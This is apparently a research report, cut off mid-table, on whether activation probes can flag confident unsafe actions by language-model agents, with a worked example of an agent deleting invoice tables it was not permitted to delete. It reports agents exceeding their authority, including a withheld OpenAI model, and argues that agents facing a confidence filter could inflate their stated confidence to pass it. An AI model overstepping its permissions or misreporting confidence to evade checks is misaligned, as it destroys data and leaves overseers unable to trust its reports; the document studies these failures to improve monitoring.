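# Can a language-model agent's internal activations tell confident unsafe actions from confident safe ones?

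## The question and how it is measured

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. It may search files, run code, write emails or change records in a database. Some of these commands cause harm or go beyond what the user permitted. A simple safeguard is to ask the model how sure it is before each action and hold back the actions with low confidence, but this fails when the model is as confident about a harmful action as about a harmless one. Some researchers therefore look for warning signs in the numbers the model computes internally before it writes the action.

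An engineer asks an agent with write access to a company's database to free up disk space, and attaches a list of tables it may delete. The agent deletes a table of expired login sessions, which is on the list. Some steps later it deletes a table of old invoices, which is not. The agent has already opened a file with a note that the company must keep those invoices for a lawsuit. Before each deletion, the surrounding software prompts the model for its confidence, and both times the model outputs 95%. A filter that blocks commands with confidence below 90% lets both through. Did the model's internal state just before the invoice deletion differ from its state just before the session deletion in a way that a monitor could have detected in time to stop the command?

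OpenAI had a problem of this kind in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had continued tasks without the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Neither article reports how confident the model was when it took these actions, so it is unclear whether a confidence filter would have caught them.

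### Agents, activations and probes

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into plans, calls external tools, retrieves documents, keeps a memory and works through many steps in an environment. The model at its centre only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To act, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a database tool and an instruction to delete the table "invoices". The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The database doesn't change until the program runs the command, so a monitor can block the deletion before then.

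To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a vector for every token, an ordered list of several thousand numbers in a large model. The next layer takes these vectors as input, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next token. The vectors are the model's activations, also known as hidden states. The model already computes them to produce its output, so reading them takes little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of misuse monitoring at Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that the extra computation is no more than that of running the monitor itself.

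That monitor is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some label from activations. The usual linear version is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector h holds the activations at one layer and one token. The probe has a list of weights w, the same length as h, and a single number b. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The probe adds b, and σ converts this total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of about 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. To train the probe, a researcher records the activations from many past actions, labels each action as unsafe (1) or safe (0), and adjusts w and b so that unsafe actions score high and safe ones score low. Training the probe does not change the language model. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations,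 and the score depends on how far h lies along that direction. An operator can then set an alarm threshold and block or review any action that scores above it.

Computing h involves two choices, one of which is the layer to read activations from. Kramár and colleagues used a single fixed layer from the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They chose it by comparing layers with cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and repeating with different parts held out.

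The other choice is which token to probe, or how to combine many tokens. A probe can score every token and take the average, take the highest score, or use the last token alone. It can also learn how much weight to give each token, in which case it is called an attention probe. McKenzie and colleagues compared six such schemes for detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The schemes that used all tokens did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. They suggest that the evidence for high stakes is spread across the whole conversation. This is a reason for caution in work on agents, where the token just before the action is the obvious one to probe.

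Averaging can also dilute the signal from a short passage in a long text. An agent's working text can run to many thousands of tokens, and the note about the lawsuit is one line of it. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One of their remedies was to replace the average with a maximum over tokens, so that a short, telling passage could still affect the result. A weak result on long agent transcripts may therefore come from the way the probe combines tokens, and a researcher has to rule this out before concluding that the activations hold no signal.

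An agent's step also offers several moments for a reading:

- After the prompt. The model has read the request and all earlier tool results, and has written nothing yet in this step. A warning here leaves the most time, but the model may not yet have settled on an action. The probes of Kramár and colleagues work at this stage: they read only what users send in.
- After the reasoning. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. A reading at its end comes closer to the decision. By then, though, the reasoning may contain a sentence such as "I will remove the invoices table", and anyone who can see the reasoning needs no probe to learn the plan.
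- During the call. The model has begun to write the command. Blocking is still possible, because the program has not run it, but the activations now also encode the words of the command itself.

The pre-action state is the activations at a token before the model has written any part of the action. It can be read after the prompt or after the reasoning, but not during the call. A probe that scores well during the call may only be detecting the name of the table in the half-written command.

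### Wrong, unsafe and uncertain

An action is wrong if it rests on a factual error or fails to do the task. It is unsafe if it causes harm or exceeds the agent's authority. The model is uncertain if its confidence is low. These three properties often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The database example shows that an action's being unsafe, being wrong and being uncertain are different properties. Deleting the invoice table is unsafe, but it is correct for the task because it frees a great deal of space, which is what the engineer wanted. The agent's 95% confidence before that deletion may even be accurate, if it referred to whether the command would free up space. If the agent had instead deleted a listed table that turned out to be empty, the action would have been safe but wrong, since it would have freed nothing. If the agent had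 wavered between two listed tables, either of which would have met the engineer's need, it would have been uncertain, but neither choice would have been wrong or unsafe.

The Astra models show the same split. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing hard tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described to the newspaper a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up at the first difficulty. If she is right, some of the training that makes agents more successful also makes them more likely to exceed their permissions, and a monitor tuned to detect task failure would be measuring the wrong thing.

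Impossible tasks help separate overstepping from success, because the agent has little to gain on the task itself. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. These are OpenAI's own figures on its own test. They were also limited evidence about Astra's successor, which OpenAI withheld within the month, partly because it had trouble staying within scope.

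The definition of an unsafe action varies between studies. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access as examples of misaligned and potentially destructive actions. In this report, an unsafe action is one (usually a tool call) that causes harm or exceeds the agent's authority, according to the labels of the study being discussed.

Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. Output-level confidence is the certainty an outside program computes from the model's token probabilities or from the agreement among several of its answers to the same request. The two can differ. For example, a model may report 95% certainty but give a different answer half the time. An action, safe or unsafe, counts as confident when its confidence, of whichever type the study uses, is at or above a fixed level.

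A probe learns to detect whatever its training labels describe, or something correlated with it. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues learned to detect high stakes, so even an excellent one could flag both deletions, since both destroy company data. The probes of Kramár and colleagues learned to detect users who seek help with cyberattacks. The engineer is not such a user, so even an excellent probe of this type could miss both deletions. Both studies show that activations can hold usable information about safety-related properties of a text. Whether activations also hold information that distinguishes a safe action from an unsafe one taken with equal confidence is a narrower question that needs a separate measure.

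### Measuring a ranking

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one unsafe case and one safe case in which the unsafe case has the higher score, with ties counted as half.

Suppose a probe gives three unsafe actions the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four safe actions the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair an unsafe action with a safe one. The unsafe action at 0.9 scores above all four safe ones, the one at 0.6 above three, and the one at 0.4 above two. The unsafe action therefore scores higher in 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score safe actions above unsafe ones.

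AUROC requires no alarm threshold, and it does not change when unsafe cases become rarer, provided that the scores within each group keep the same distribution. Both properties can mislead anyone who wants to use the probe. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than an operator could handle. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet in their main comparison, with the threshold set so that only 1% of low-stakes cases would trigger an alarm, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model they used as a monitor detected 55%.

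### Ranking among the confident cases

A high AUROC over all of an agent's actions is not yet an answer to the question about the two deletions, because it may rest on pairs that a confidence filter would have sorted out anyway. The remedy is to compute the same number among the confident cases alone. Write s for the probe's score and t for the confidence level that counts as high. The within-confidence AUROC is

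Pr[ s(unsafe) > s(safe) | confidence at or above t ]

where the condition applies to both members of the pair, and ties again count as half. In words: pick at random one confident unsafe action and one confident safe action. How often does the unsafe one score higher?

An example with round numbers makes the difference plain. An agent takes 1,000 decisions.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
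| Confidence at or above t | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Confidence below t | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All decisions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Confidence helps predict which decisions are unsafe here, since 30% of the low-confidence decisions are unsafe and only 5% of the high-confidence ones are. Suppose a probe has learned only whether confidence is low, so it scores every low-confidence decision 1 and every other decision 0. Pairing each of the 100 unsafe decisions with each of the 900 safe ones gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, which fall into four groups according to whether each decision in the pair is low-confidence or high-confidence.

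| Unsafe decision | Safe decision | Number of pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low confidence | high confidence | 60 × 760 = 45,600 | 1 | 45,600 |
| low confidence | low confidence | 60 × 140 = 8,400 | ½ | 4,200 |
| high confidence | high confidence | 40 × 760 = 30,400 | ½ | 15,200 |
| high confidence | low confidence | 40 × 140 = 5,600 | 0 | 0 |

The total credit is 65,000, so the overall AUROC is 65,000 / 90,000, or 0.72, which would look respectable in a paper. But the probe gives every confident decision the same score, so all 30,400 pairs among them are ties and the within-confidence AUROC is exactly 0.50. The probe therefore can't help distinguish the 40 unsafe actions that pass the confidence filter from the confident safe ones.

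Overall AUROC can also understate how well a probe ranks confident decisions. Consider a probe that ranks them perfectly but gives each low-confidence decision either the highest or the lowest score at random, with equal probability. It gets full credit on the 30,400 confident pairs and, on average, half credit on the remaining 59,600, so its overall AUROC is 0.67 even though its within-confidence AUROC is 1. Anyone comparing the two probes by overall AUROC would choose the one that only repeats the confidence filter over the one that catches everything the filter misses.

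Lin and colleagues found a related effect in real agent runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. Averaging over all stages of the runs could hide overconfidence that appeared only late, so they had to examine different run lengths separately to find it. They studied how well confidence matches success, not unsafe actions, but the statistical problem is the same.

Even with a good within-confidence AUROC, a monitor may raise more alarms than an operator can handle. If the rates McKenzie and colleagues reported carried over to the example, which is not guaranteed, a 1% false-alarm setting would catch about 17 of the 40 confident unsafe actions and raise about 8 false alarms. A looser setting that flagged 20% of the safe cases would stop 152 harmless actions.

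No published study of agents' unsafe actions appears to report a probe's within-confidence AUROC. The existing evidence comes from experiments on factual errors that hold confidence fixed, and from experiments on agents' actions that do not control for it.

### What a convincing test needs

The labels should come from the environment. In the database case, this means checking which tables the agent had permission to delete and which ones disappeared, rather than asking somebody to judge from the transcript whether it looks dangerous. McKenzie and colleagues took their labels from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and discarded the cases that it rated as ambiguous or was unsure about. They checked samples by hand and found good agreement. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to detect what a text indicates about the stakes. The same procedure would distort a test of confident unsafe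 actions, because labels derived from the text favour what a reader can see there, and the discarded ambiguous cases may be the ones in which an agent oversteps with full confidence.

Researchers must choose the confidence threshold t before they see the results. A researcher who tries 80, 90, 95 and 99% and reports only the best result can get an impressive figure from noise, especially because there are fewer unsafe cases as t rises. The alarm threshold on the probe's score must also be chosen in advance. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on validation data, which they deliberately drew from a different distribution than the test data so that the threshold would not benefit from close similarity between the two.

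Training and test cases must also come from different scenarios, not just different runs of the same scenario. If the invoice table appears in both sets, the probe can learn that the word "invoices" goes with unsafe deletions and score well without using any information about what the model was about to do. A probe that works only on familiar scenarios would be of little use to a company whose agent encounters a new database every week. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and every test set differed from the training data in some way. Performance fell under some of these shifts, and recovering it required both more varied training data and a better probe design.

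The probe also has to beat simpler methods, called baselines. A text baseline is a classifier or a second language model that predicts the same label from the visible text alone, up to the token at which the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues used three Gemini models with a fixed prompt as text baselines, and tried eight other prompts without significant improvement. Their best probes matched the two stronger models at a small fraction of the cost. Such a match is a success for a company that has to screen all of its traffic, but it would be disappointing for the question about the two deletions, because it would mean that a careful reader could have found the warning in the text and that the activations added only speed.

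McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a language-model monitor's score worked better than using either alone, even where the monitor was the weaker of the two. They take this as a sign that the two methods make different mistakes. They may be right, but averaging two imperfect scores often helps because their random errors cancel out, and two monitors reading the same text could show the same gain. A fairer test would compare a probe and a text monitor against two text monitors.

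Confidence itself should be a baseline, even within the confident group. With a cut-off at 90%, confidence can still vary from 91 to 99%, and if unsafe actions cluster at 91%, confidence alone can help distinguish them from safe ones. Cruder cues, such as the number of the current step, should also be baselines. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. If agents act unsafely more often late in a run, a probe could score above chance just by detecting how long the agent has been at work.

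One way to remove such cues is to build matched pairs, in which the two cases differ only in the fact that makes one of the actions unsafe. The session deletion and the invoice deletion are not a matched pair, because they involve different tables at different points in the run. In a matched version, the agent deletes the invoice table both times, at the same step and with the same stated confidence. According to the note in one run, the company must keep the invoices for the lawsuit; according to the note in the other, the lawsuit is over and the invoices can be deleted. A text baseline still has access to the note, so the comparison with that baseline is still needed.

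## What models' stated confidence says about unsafe behaviour

The case for reading activations depends on stated confidence failing to separate unsafe actions from safe ones. If an agent reported 95% confidence before a permitted deletion and 60% before a forbidden one, a simple confidence threshold could stop the forbidden one without a probe. The evidence that stated confidence fails in this way is indirect, because the best study with harm labels did not collect it and the studies that did scored something other than harm.

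### Confidence in harmful and mistaken answers

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 openly available models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions. Before any model ran, a radiologist marked which wrong options could do harm. The radiologist labelled an option "high-risk" if it could plausibly lead to injury, delay or serious mismanagement when a doctor acted on it. The stricter label "unsafe" was for options that directly support a dangerous diagnosis or recommendation.

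The researchers measured output-level confidence by asking a model the same question several times with random sampling switched on. Confidence was 100% if every sample picked the same option and fell as the answers varied more. The study therefore tests a filter based on agreement among samples, and its results apply only by analogy to a filter that asks the model to state its confidence as a number.

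| What the model had to work with | Confidence when correct | On high-risk errors | On unsafe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 94.9% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| A doctor's summary plus one distracting sentence | 98.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 96.8% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 91.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Of these, the multi-step search is closest to an agent's work. With it, the gap in stated confidence between correct answers and high-risk errors shrank to under four points. Confident dangerous errors were more common than when models answered from the question alone in 18 of the 34 models and less common in 14, even though average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%. However, the models all read the same report from an agent's search and did not run the search themselves.

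Stated confidence is still of some use, since on average it was lower on dangerous answers in every row. With the question alone, high-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence made up 8.0%. Holding back answers below 80% confidence would therefore have stopped about a third of the high-risk errors. With the search report, the shares were 10.3% and 8.0%, so the same filter would have stopped less than a quarter. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many correct answers it would also hold back, which can't be worked out from the averages.

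The labels are also less reliable than the percentages make them look. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, agreed with the high-risk labels on 59.8% of the options and with the unsafe labels on 79.4%. Unsafe answers were also rare. When models were given the question alone, they answered unsafely on 1.8% of the 200 questions, or fewer than four per model. Unlike the invoice deletion, an unsafe answer in this benchmark is always wrong.

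In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) studied the confidence that models state as they act by having them play a chess variant. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but doesn't know which piece that is. From the fourth turn on, a player can transfer the royal status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model returned a move and, in the same response, a list of opposing pieces with the probability that each was the royal one. The software recorded which piece was actually royal, so Joshi could check each probability after the game.

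Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be the royal piece. Only one of them was. The first batch of games gave 0 of 22, and a second batch, run as a replication, gave 1 of 40. Joshi also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). At captures, the model's probabilities scored 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for a rule that gave every opposing piece the same probability.

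Other models did better, but on very few cases. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, the same model with a larger token budget in 4 of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The last figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The 1 in 62 result comes from one model, which had already ranked as the worst calibrated of fifteen in a separate benchmark, as Joshi acknowledges.

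The hit rate is low partly because of how the game works. A piece is often open to capture because the opponent has little reason to protect it, so captured pieces are seldom royal. Once royal status could move between pieces, no predictor Joshi tried reliably did better than giving each piece equal probability, not even a program with full access to the game's internal state. The model erred by reporting more than 50% confidence when nobody could have justified it.

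The moves were also only loosely tied to the stated beliefs. Joshi looked at 91 captures before which the model had named two or more candidates for the royal piece. In 73.6% of them, it captured a piece that was not on its list. In one game it put 70% and 20% on two pieces, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third was the royal one. Its stated confidence was about which piece was royal, and that belief hadn't decided the move. A filter on an agent's confidence can likewise rely on confidence in a belief that didn't determine the action.

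### A case where stated confidence works

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) gives the best evidence that stated confidence can be useful for a safety-related question. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from harmless to clearly harmful, each in several wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and Gondil compared its response with its prediction.

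Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.017. To compute this error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The model's average gap was therefore 1.7 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Accuracy overall | Share of predictions at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy on the rest (approx.) |
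|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

If an operator sent every Sonnet 4.5 prediction with a confidence rating below 5 to a person, that person would review about 15% of cases and catch about two thirds of the errors. The same rule for GPT-5.2 would send 13% of cases to review and catch a fifth of the errors. The other 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came at top confidence, but so did 87% of all its predictions, so neither a high nor a low rating is much evidence of whether a prediction is right. Llama's less confident predictions were more accurate than its confident ones, so the same rule would hold back the more accurate predictions.

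So it is unsafe to assume that stated confidence fails, or that a result for one model holds for another. Gondil's figures also depend on how one counts refusals. Treating partial refusals as compliance changed accuracy by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models and lowered GPT-5.2's to 56.8%. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was below 80% on requests it refused only some of the time, and operators most need help with these borderline cases.

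The model also predicts only what it will do, not whether doing it would cause harm, so it scores as accurate if it predicts that it will help with a dangerous request and then does.

### From confidence to the decision to act

Confidence could prevent bad actions without any outside filter if models held back when they were unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points, with the value of λ given in the prompt. For a model with confidence c, answering is worth on average

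c − (1 − c)λ

which is above zero only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

The models kept answering almost every question even when the researchers raised the penalty to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little. The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

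Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have a usable estimate of their uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their estimates on this exam were of doubtful use. Calibration errors ran from 0.47 to 0.85, so stated confidence was typically off by about 50 points or more. Even with the formula applied, every model scored below zero, while always abstaining would have scored zero. Much of the gain from the formula may have come from answering fewer questions. The results do support the second claim, since the models' decisions did not follow from their stated confidence, even when the prompt raised the stakes.

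Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much closer link between confidence and behaviour. They gave models four-option trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the repeated questions. Its first-round confidence, computed from its token probabilities, was by far the best predictor of which questions it abstained on.

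To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added a scaled version of the resulting vector to the activations while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Such a large change is hard to explain unless the decision to abstain depends on something the vector encodes. The vector may partly encode the choice to abstain rather than confidence alone, because the researchers picked the original 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining.

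Wang and colleagues left the models to work out a threshold from a penalty, while Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold outright in the last part of their experiment. Abstention rose as the stated threshold rose, but it also depended on how the instruction was worded. Gemma hardly abstained under the first version, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention. A company that hasn't tested its own prompt cannot count on an agent to hold back when unsure.

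In Gemma, activations at the last token before the answer, which corresponds to the pre-action state, explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence. A probe on the same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 achieved by the token probabilities. The activations just before the answer were thus much more closely related to the model's confidence than to its correctness. This result comes from one mid-sized model answering trivia questions, but it is a reason not to assume that activations always predict correctness better than token probabilities do.

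### What the reported number measures

If confidence drives the decision and predicts correctness poorly, it may not be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in a follow-up study with eight models. Each model answered a question and then reported its confidence in a separate prompt. It was not told until later that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to a user, or withdraw it. The study could therefore compare, on the same questions, how well the reported confidence predicted whether the answer was right and how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it.

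Stated confidence predicted whether a model would later keep or withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across models, question sets and prompt wordings. Part of this gap could arise even if stated confidence only measures the evidence for an answer. If a model withdraws every answer whose confidence is below some level, confidence will predict the withdrawals very well, however poorly it estimates truth. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities, which are the best available measure of evidence for the answer in models that don't reason first. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

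Activations showed the same split. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before any mention of a second stage, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, so the decision signal was distinct from the correctness signal. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. In this test, most of the signal appeared after the model had answered, which is too late for a monitor that has to read the pre-action state.

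These experiments tested question answering, where committing meant showing an answer to an imaginary user. If the result extends to agents, though, it explains why confidence would separate the two deletions so poorly. The agent went on to carry out both. If stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to go ahead, it will be high for nearly every action that reaches the filter, safe or unsafe, because the agent has already dropped the actions it was not ready to take.

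### When the report decides whether the agent may act

The models in these experiments gained nothing by reporting high confidence, but an agent whose actions must pass a confidence filter has an incentive to inflate its reports. The argument for this rests on only a few assumptions.

Let p be the probability that an action is acceptable, given everything the agent has read, and let r be the confidence the agent reports. If r is at least the threshold t, the action runs without review. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

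1. The report has no effect except at the filter. Nobody later rewards an accurate r or penalises an inaccurate one.
2. For some actions with p below t, proceeding without review serves the agent's objective better than waiting, by an amount g greater than zero. The objective is whatever training has shaped the agent to achieve, such as finishing the task.
3. The agent can output any r, whatever p is.
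4. The agent's reports tend to be the ones that best serve its objective, either because it works this out or because training has reinforced reports that led to finished tasks.

The agent loses nothing by reporting a confidence of t or more (first and third assumptions) and gains g by doing so (second assumption), so it reports t or more (fourth assumption). If the second assumption holds for every action, every report meets the threshold and the filter blocks nothing. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like these, which can be sent without penalty and are never checked.

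An operator can attack the first assumption by charging the agent for inaccurate reports. Let y be 1 if the action proves acceptable and 0 if not, and let the charge be k(r − y)². The expected charge is

k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

which is smallest when r equals p, so without a filter honesty would be the best policy. With a filter, raising the report from p to t adds k(t − p)² to the charge and gains g. Inflation therefore pays whenever t − p is less than √(g/k). With t = 0.9, g = 0.04 and k = 1, the square root is 0.2, and the agent reports 0.9 for every action whose true p lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A larger k narrows this band but does not close it.

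The charge also requires someone to find out y. If nobody notices that the invoices are gone, the action will be recorded as acceptable and the forecast as good.

The second assumption is plausible for agents trained to finish tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and not giving up, which suggests why. The fourth assumption has little support so far. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed as the penalty in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 100, although a model that adjusted its reports to the stakes would have responded to the increase. In Kumaran's experiment, the models reported their confidence before they had any reason to inflate it. The danger is greater in training, where an agent that spends many episodes with a filter in place could come to report high confidence without ever reasoning about the filter. None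 of these studies trained a model in that way. Joshi cites evidence that the reward models used in ordinary training favour confident wording regardless of quality, which would raise stated confidence for a different reason.

An agent that always reports 95% can do so without computing an honest p, and it may never compute one. The argument therefore does not show that the activations contain an honest p.

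### Token probabilities and repeated samples

Confidence measured from token probabilities avoids some of these problems, because the agent does not choose the number directly. In the four models that Kumaran ran without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in words.

Token probabilities did not keep this advantage in models that reason before they answer, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. A likely cause is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer token is close to certain whether or not the answer is right. Agents often reason before they act, too. Once an agent's reasoning contains "I will remove the invoices table", the word "invoices" in the command is almost guaranteed, and its probability has little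 to do with whether the plan was good. Averaging over the whole command would be even less informative, since most of its tokens are fixed syntax.

Agreement among repeated samples can also reflect uncertainty in the reasoning that leads to an action. The operator could pause the database agent before the deletion, have the model rewrite the step 20 times from the same starting point, including its reasoning, and count how often it picks the invoice table. This takes 20 times the computation. It would detect an agent whose choice varies between samples, but would miss one that makes the same bad choice every time. Stable errors like this were a large part of the problem in the radiology study. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option when given only the question. On the single worst question, all 34 were wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk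 option.

Using several different models doesn't fully solve this. Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote without added evidence, and on average all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. In one group of large models from three developers, this happened on 9.0% of questions when the models had retrieved passages to read. A filter that flags disagreement would also raise false alarms whenever an agent wavers between two permitted tables.

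There is little reason to expect output-level confidence to succeed where stated confidence fails for agents' unsafe actions, because it works best when models answer immediately and each question has a single correct answer.

### "This will work" and "this is permitted"

All of these measures depend on what the confidence is about. Suppose the agent makes 100 deletions, reports 95% confidence before each, and 95 of them free up the space it expected. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated as a forecast that the deletion will work. All 100 tables might have been on the engineer's list, or only 60. Calibration requires only that a share r of the actions reported with confidence r succeed, whether or not the agent had permission to take them.

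An agent can even be more confident about unsafe actions than about safe ones. If the tables that the company must keep are also the largest, deleting them is the surest way to free space, so an accurate agent will be more confident about the forbidden deletions than about the permitted ones. Treating higher stated confidence as a sign of safety would then rank the actions worse than chance, even if the agent reported its confidence honestly and carefully.

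An operator can instead ask the agent how sure it is that it is allowed to delete this table. Sonnet 4.5's results on its own refusals suggest that a model's stated confidence about limits may be useful, although those limits came from its training, not from a note in a company's files. An agent could also report 95% on this question if the note about the lawsuit is still in its context but no longer reflected in its output. An agent that recognises the harm and acts anyway might report a low number, and then a filter would stop the deletion without a probe. Confidence about permission is therefore the stronger baseline for a probe to beat, but none of these studies asked an agent for it.

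## Experiments on confident factual errors

Experiments on question answering come closer to the comparison between the two deletions. Researchers take answers that a model gives with high confidence, separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and test whether the activations differ. Comparing the deletions requires the same design, except that the label is safety instead of correctness.

### Unanimous answers about company accounts

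*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions about companies' financial filings. The study is separate from the penalty experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Each question came with an excerpt from a filing, including a table. The model had to find one to three figures and compute something from them, such as a percentage change. It reasoned in writing before giving a final number. A program marked that number correct if it was within 2% of the known answer, and allowed for some differences in scale (12% and 0.12 counted as the same).

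Wang measured confidence by having the model answer once, always taking the most probable token, and then sampling eight more answers at random. The first answer counted as confident if all eight samples agreed with it. Confidence here means agreement among the model's outputs, not a number that the model stated.

All eight samples can also agree when the model is slightly inconsistent. If it gives a particular answer 90% of the time, all eight samples will give that answer with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The confident group therefore includes some answers on which the model is slightly inconsistent, and part of a probe's score may come from detecting them.

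The main dataset, FinQA, supplied about 6,100 questions. The last three columns of the table below give the within-confidence AUROC, with wrong answers in place of unsafe actions.

| Model | Share of answers that were unanimous | Share of those that were wrong | Best output-level score | Probe on the prompt alone | Probe on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
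| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | about 20% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

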